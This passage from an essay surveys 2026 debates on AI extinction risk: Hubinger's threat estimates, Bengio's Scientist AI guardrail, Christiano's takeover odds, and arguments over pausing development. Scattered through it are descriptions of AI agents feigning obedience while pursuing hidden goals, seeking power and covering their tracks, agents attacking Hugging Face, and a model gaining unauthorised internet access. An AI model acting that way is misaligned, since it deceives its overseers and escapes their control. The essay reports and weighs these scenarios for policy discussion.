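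They also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. They argue that tools already give people power far beyond what their biology allows, and that AI is another tool. They make the testable prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If that is true, most of Yudkowsky's scenarios fail, because his AI wins largely by predicting and manipulating people.

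The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits their account in some ways. Revoking access, an ordinary security measure, stopped it, and OpenAI's failure to use its monitors was a familiar kind of human error. But the agents that attacked were still in testing. Slow adoption protects people from products that hospitals and banks haven't bought yet, but not from a model that gets out of the laboratory before it goes on sale.

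Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy conflicts directly with Yudkowsky's. They think that restricting AI to a few approved organisations would concentrate power and make society depend on those few never failing. They prefer resilience, which means helping many institutions to detect and survive attacks. This is a good policy if failures are local, but even a resilient society would lose to the kind of superintelligence Yudkowsky describes. The choice between the two policies therefore depends on whether such a superintelligence is possible, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt for reasons close to Pinker's.

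### Whether good behaviour will last

Hubinger has a higher opinion of today's AI than most people who fear extinction do. In his November 2025 essay, he asked whether he would rather see the future shaped by the wishes of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, or those of an average person. Following a 2004 proposal by Yudkowsky, he considered what each would want with more knowledge and better reasoning. He thought it would be close and that he would probably pick Claude.

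He can say this because people can still read what these models do and notice when it goes wrong. He compares the task of removing such visible faults to building the steam engine, and expects developers to manage it. But he thinks that alignment as a whole could turn out to be as hard as the Apollo programme, since a model cleverer than its supervisors may have faults they can't see. In early 2024, he estimated how likely each of three threats was to be a catastrophic problem:

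- **Text prediction alone produces a model with bad goals:** 5–10%. By November 2025 he had lowered this to 1–5%.
- **Later training brings out a bad character from the many that a model can imitate:** 10–15%.
- **Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, produces agents that seek power:** 20–25%.

If the three are independent, his original figures give a 32–43% chance that at least one becomes a catastrophic problem. People might still solve the problem, so this range is consistent with his estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade.

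The threat from long tasks is closest to Yudkowsky's account. A model trained to make a business grow over several years has a reason to gather money and influence. If it acquires some other goal on the way, it has the same reason as the waiting AI to appear obedient, and training that scores only behaviour won't correct the goal. Hubinger wrote that developers had done little training on long tasks so far, so he could learn little about this threat from the decent conduct of present models.

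He even accepts a version of the one-try argument. He expects developers will eventually have to "one-shot" alignment, by designing a training process they trust without being able to check its result. He would prepare by testing the process on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give bad goals so that they know what a correct test should find. The two men agree on much of the problem, but Yudkowsky doubts that results from weaker, safe models carry over to a dangerous superintelligence.

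Bengio would rather avoid the problem by changing what AI learns. His proposal, Scientist AI, was the subject of an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours in April 2026. According to Wiblin, developers would train a network to estimate the probability that a statement is true, instead of training it to continue a text or please a rater, as they do today. Such a predictor would have no preferences about the world, just as a weather model has none about the weather. Companies could first use it as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the predictor would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and a program would block the action if that probability is too high. Later, they could build an agent from the predictor by using it to find actions that would probably achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

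Bengio says he has mathematical conditions under which the chance of the AI doing harm of its own accord is vanishingly small. It would have to be that small because agents could act so often. If agents took a billion actions a day, a guardrail that blocked any action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm could still let through up to 1,000 harmful actions a day, even with perfect estimates. With a one-in-a-trillion threshold, the limit would be about one every three years. Nobody could confirm estimates that small by experience, so developers would have to trust the mathematics, and a proof covers a real network only if its training meets the conditions.

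Money and time are further obstacles. LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, had raised about $35 million, and a version to match the leading models would cost billions. Critics told Wiblin's programme that the design could arrive too late to matter. Bengio answers that even a 1% chance of everyone dying justifies trying several approaches. He accepts that somebody could remove the guardrail, so he also wants a treaty. Unlike Yudkowsky's, it would let members build advanced AI, but they would have to develop it safely, share the benefits, and promise not to use it to dominate other countries.

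### How much time is left

Christiano's estimates have risen quickly. In April 2023, he put the chance that powerful AI would lead to an AI takeover at around 20%, without giving a timeframe. On September 9, 2026, he put the chance of catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). In an interview published on November 16, he told Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and much higher if companies went ahead at full speed.

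That wording is loose, because in terms of odds 4% is also closer to 10% than to 1%. But the week before, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he had sounded more worried than in September. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes him as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that, within a year, AI misalignment would stop his listeners living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. That estimate covers more than a takeover, which may explain why it is higher. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that he called the previous three to six months "extremely alarming".

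*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives two of the board member's reasons: systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and METR had published its estimate that Anthropic was speeding up. Speed worries him so much, he wrote in his September statement, because once AI can do all of AI research, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the decade or so since the transformer. Companies would be making that progress with agents they had trained to get as much reward as possible, and those agents might learn to seek power and cover their tracks.

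Christiano's account of how things go wrong has changed less than his dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, apart from the timing, it is close to what Christiano might have said in 2016. Some of his disagreement with Yudkowsky also remains. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Dividing his 10% chance of takeover by a third gives about a 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives that soon. His actual figure is probably higher, since the 10% allows for some slowing down, but it would still be well below Yudkowsky's, as is his "coin flip" for the fastest path.

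Kokotajlo is closer to Yudkowsky, but his forecast is conditional. When Patel introduced him as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everybody within a few years, Kokotajlo said he doesn't expect everyone to be dead in a couple of years, but that people will probably lose control if the companies don't slow down substantially. Erdil thinks an intelligence explosion is much less likely. However, according to Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that even Erdil's odds are high enough for the world to need a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if the plan might include a global treaty.

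### Whether it is too early to pause

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. Patel published the conversation under the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Erdil's forecasts suggest another reason, though this is an inference. Governments may have the patience for only one long pause. If full automation is likely to come around 2040, a pause in 2027 would use up that patience on systems that are not very dangerous, and researchers would have only weak models to study.

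If it is likely to come in 2027 or 2028, waiting for the public to understand could mean waiting until it has already happened. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, whose group AI Impacts ran the survey of 2,778 researchers, makes a broader argument for stopping early. She thinks stopping AI too much would do far less harm than stopping it too little. She also sees little risk that people would never start again, and compares that fear to a burning man's refusal to have the fire put out in case he is cold afterwards. The comparison assumes that the danger is already present, which Erdil disputes.

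Christiano has an argument for acting now that doesn't depend on present models being dangerous. He told Patel that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. A company that discovers in the middle of an intelligence explosion that its AI is misbehaving can slow down only if nobody else has its methods, because a rival who had stolen them could race ahead. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. He thought fixing the security problems would take months, possibly six to twelve. He admitted that few people share his view.

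Christiano and Yudkowsky both want to stop research on algorithms, but for different reasons. Yudkowsky wants a limit on chips to stay effective for decades, while Christiano wants to keep the option of slowing down later. Christiano would be satisfied with a year's pause if companies used it well, but Yudkowsky would want the pause to continue until somebody knew how to align a superintelligence.

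### Where views have moved since 2023

Kraus notes in a Lawfare review that Yudkowsky's pessimism has not changed since 2022, when he wrote that survival was "unattainable". When Roose asked whether advances in interpretability had changed his mind, Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed their mind about rocks falling off cliffs.

Bengio has changed his mind twice. He told Wiblin that before ChatGPT he had known about loss of control for more than a decade but paid little attention, partly because he wanted to feel good about his own work on making AI smarter. Worry about his children's future made him take it seriously. By April 2026, he thought he saw a technical way to avoid losing control by accident, and considered it more likely that a small group of people would use AI to seize power. His most urgent request to companies was still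 about control, asking them not to let an AI they can't trust design the next one.

Company staff also speak more openly. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI development. In September, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted voluntary slowdowns to become "commonplace" until the industry had safety standards. Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. Roose had seen little prospect of such a debate a year earlier, but a bill in one country is still far from a treaty.

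More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help them "pace" AI. Most signers want something milder than Yudkowsky's halt. They want better chatbots, medicine and science, and object only to an intelligence explosion. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), the safety advocate Daniel Eth compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off.

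Critics suspect that the companies are advertising how powerful their products are, or inviting rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Wilkins asks why anyone who believes what Christiano says would join OpenAI's board. Christiano says he joined because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". The OpenAI Foundation gave him a seat on its board and on its safety committee, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

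### Whether a company will stop by itself

In *Against SURA* (October 31, 2026), Alexander argues against companies stopping on their own with no plan for what follows. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Like Yudkowsky, he prefers a global pause that lasts for decades. If that fails, he wants the companies that care most about alignment to stay in front, then stop together shortly before superintelligence and use their whole lead for alignment research. A six-month lead would give them six months of research with help from very capable AIs. He argues that if they stop now, a less careful company will take the lead and that research time will be lost.

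Geoffrey Irving replied three days later with *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), which proposes that one company stop its research into more capable AI and move the staff to alignment and products. The company would resume the research if its rivals didn't follow, which limits what it can lose. The company can also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everybody. Irving concedes that a conditional pause would require the company to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really joined, and companies don't usually act on such evidence.

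Axios reported on August 18, 2026, that OpenAI would pause some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) for two weeks. On September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

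The pauses show that a leading company can stop expensive work in the middle of a race and resume it with better safeguards. They also fit Irving's proposal better than Yudkowsky's, because OpenAI chose the terms itself. But each lasted about two weeks and followed a fault that engineers could find and fix. Two weeks is a small part of even a two-month lead, so OpenAI risked little by stopping. Neither pause tested whether companies would stop for decades, as Yudkowsky wants, over a danger they may be unable to demonstrate.
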